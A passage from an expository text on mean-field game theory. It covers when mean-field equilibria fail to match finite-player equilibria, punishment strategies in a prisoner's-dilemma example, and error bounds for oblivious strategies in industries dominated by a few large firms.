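If players start evenly split, any game longer than 1/2 has three solutions. If 60 percent start on A, a lead of 0.2, the threshold is about 1.02. Even if everyone starts on A, a game longer than 2 has three solutions.

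With a duration of 2 and 60 percent of players starting on A, there are three mean-field solutions. In the first, 95 percent finish on A. In the second, only 8 percent do, because players expect B to win and switch in time to make that happen. In the third, 47 percent finish on A.

The exact game's only symmetric equilibrium approaches the first of these solutions. Players in the exact game never leave the majority, so an early lead can only grow. They stay because everyone prefers the leading side near the end of the game, which makes that side more attractive at every earlier moment too. In the mean-field game, players respond to a path they all expect, and that path can include a reversal.

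Exploitability is a poor test here of whether a mean-field solution is close to the exact equilibrium. With many players, each of the three mean-field strategies is close to a best reply as long as everyone else uses it. Checking the exploitability of the solution with 8 percent on A would therefore reveal no problem, even though players who watch the counts would never behave that way in equilibrium.

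If one side starts ahead, convergence has the usual rates, of order $1/N$ for values and $1/\sqrt N$ for the players' paths. But the constants grow without limit as the start approaches an even split, where the limiting value function jumps. In a game that starts exactly level, Cecchin and colleagues expect each side to win with equal probability in the limit. The population path would then be random even though the game has no common shock and no large player.

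In this example, the equilibrium that the finite game selects also solves a single optimisation problem for the whole population. But a modeller who finds several mean-field equilibria cannot simply choose the one with the lowest cost per player. Cecchin and colleagues describe a related model by Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom in which that equilibrium is not among those selected. Solving a smaller version of the game exactly is a safer guide if it's feasible.

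### Punishing a single player

Some exact equilibria have no mean-field counterpart. *Discrete Mean Field Games: Existence of Equilibria and Convergence* (Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, 2019) gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma. Each player is in one of two states, Cooperate or Defect. From time to time, a randomly chosen player may switch. If a share $z_D$ of the population defects, a cooperator's cost per unit of time is $1+2z_D$ and a defector's is $2z_D$.

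Defecting always saves a player 1, and with infinitely many players, one player's defection doesn't affect anyone else's behaviour. So the only mean-field equilibrium is for everyone to defect, which eventually costs each player 2 per unit of time.

In the finite game, players can cooperate as long as everyone else does and defect as soon as anyone else has. This is a Markov strategy because it depends only on the current counts. Suppose everyone starts by cooperating, players discount future costs at rate 0.5, and each gets a chance to switch once per unit of time on average. A player who keeps cooperating has a total discounted cost of 2. A player who defects has lower costs at first, but the others gradually follow, and the total comes to about 2.67 in a large population. Nobody gains by defecting first, so cooperation is an equilibrium. It remains one however many players there are, and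 its costs are well below those of the mean-field equilibrium.

When the game has a fixed end, this threat no longer works. Everyone defects at the last moment, whatever happened before, so by backward induction everyone defects throughout. Doncel and colleagues restore the threat by adding a third state, Punish. Once everyone is punishing, nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, so the threat is credible even at the end. Players cooperate for a while and then all defect, but if anyone defects early, they all switch to Punish. This is an equilibrium if the game is long enough, and players do better in it than in either mean-field equilibrium, where everyone defects throughout or everyone punishes throughout.

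These examples don't contradict the convergence theorems, which assume that values change smoothly with the distribution. The examples violate this assumption because one player's defection changes the distribution by only $1/N$ but completely changes everyone else's behaviour. Doncel and colleagues also prove that when players may respond only to the time and their own state, equilibria always have mean-field equilibria as their limits, provided that costs are continuous and transition rates do not change too abruptly with the distribution.

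The cooperative equilibrium also seems fragile, because it requires thousands of players to notice one defector and never to defect by accident. If each player had even a small chance of defecting by accident, somebody in a large population would do so almost immediately and cooperation would collapse. The mean-field prediction is therefore more convincing for thousands of small traders than for five airlines that can see each other's prices.

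Convergence can also fail when players have finitely many actions and the exact game has several equilibria. In the examples that Cecchin and colleagues cite, the mean-field equilibrium is unique, but one sequence of exact equilibria approaches it and another does not. In such games, uniqueness of the mean-field equilibrium does not guarantee that the players will reach it.

### Industries with a few large firms

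The number of firms in an industry can be a misleading guide to how accurate the mean-field answer is. Weintraub and colleagues study oblivious strategies, in which firms ignore competitors' current states. They prove that the average gain from watching competitors shrinks to zero as the market grows if the industry satisfies a "light-tail" condition. The condition concerns how much a small change in the share of firms at each quality level could affect any firm's profit, in percentage terms. Levels where this effect is very large must be so rare that they contribute almost nothing to the average effect, however large the market becomes. In practice, this usually excludes industries that a few very large firms continue to dominate as the market grows.

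Suppose each small firm's profit is inversely proportional to the total size of the industry. If the industry has an average of 2,000 small firms, each of size 1, Poisson fluctuations in their number typically change the total by about 2 percent, which firms can safely ignore.

If an average of one giant of size 1,000 replaces half of those firms, the average total stays the same and there are still about 1,000 firms. But if the number of giants is also Poisson, there is no giant 37 percent of the time, and every small firm then earns about twice as much as when there is one giant. A firm that ignores whether a giant is present will often invest far too much or too little.

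The error can also be bounded for a particular industry without solving the exact game. If all its competitors use oblivious strategies, a firm cannot influence them, so watching them only helps it to predict its own profits. Let $D$ be the average error in a period's profit from assuming that competitors are at their long-run average, taking the firm's own quality level with the largest error in each case. The exploitability, averaged over the industry's long-run states, is then at most

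$$\frac{2D}{1-\beta}.$$

A program can estimate $D$ by simulating the industry. With a discount factor of 0.925, the bound is about 27 times $D$, so it is informative only if the average error in profits is small.

Even a very small error bound does not show that firms would behave the same way in an exact equilibrium, where competitors react to one another. Weintraub and colleagues compare the approximation with exact equilibria only for industries of up to four firms. For industries with hundreds of firms, where the approximation is most useful, the evidence comes from theorems and error bounds.
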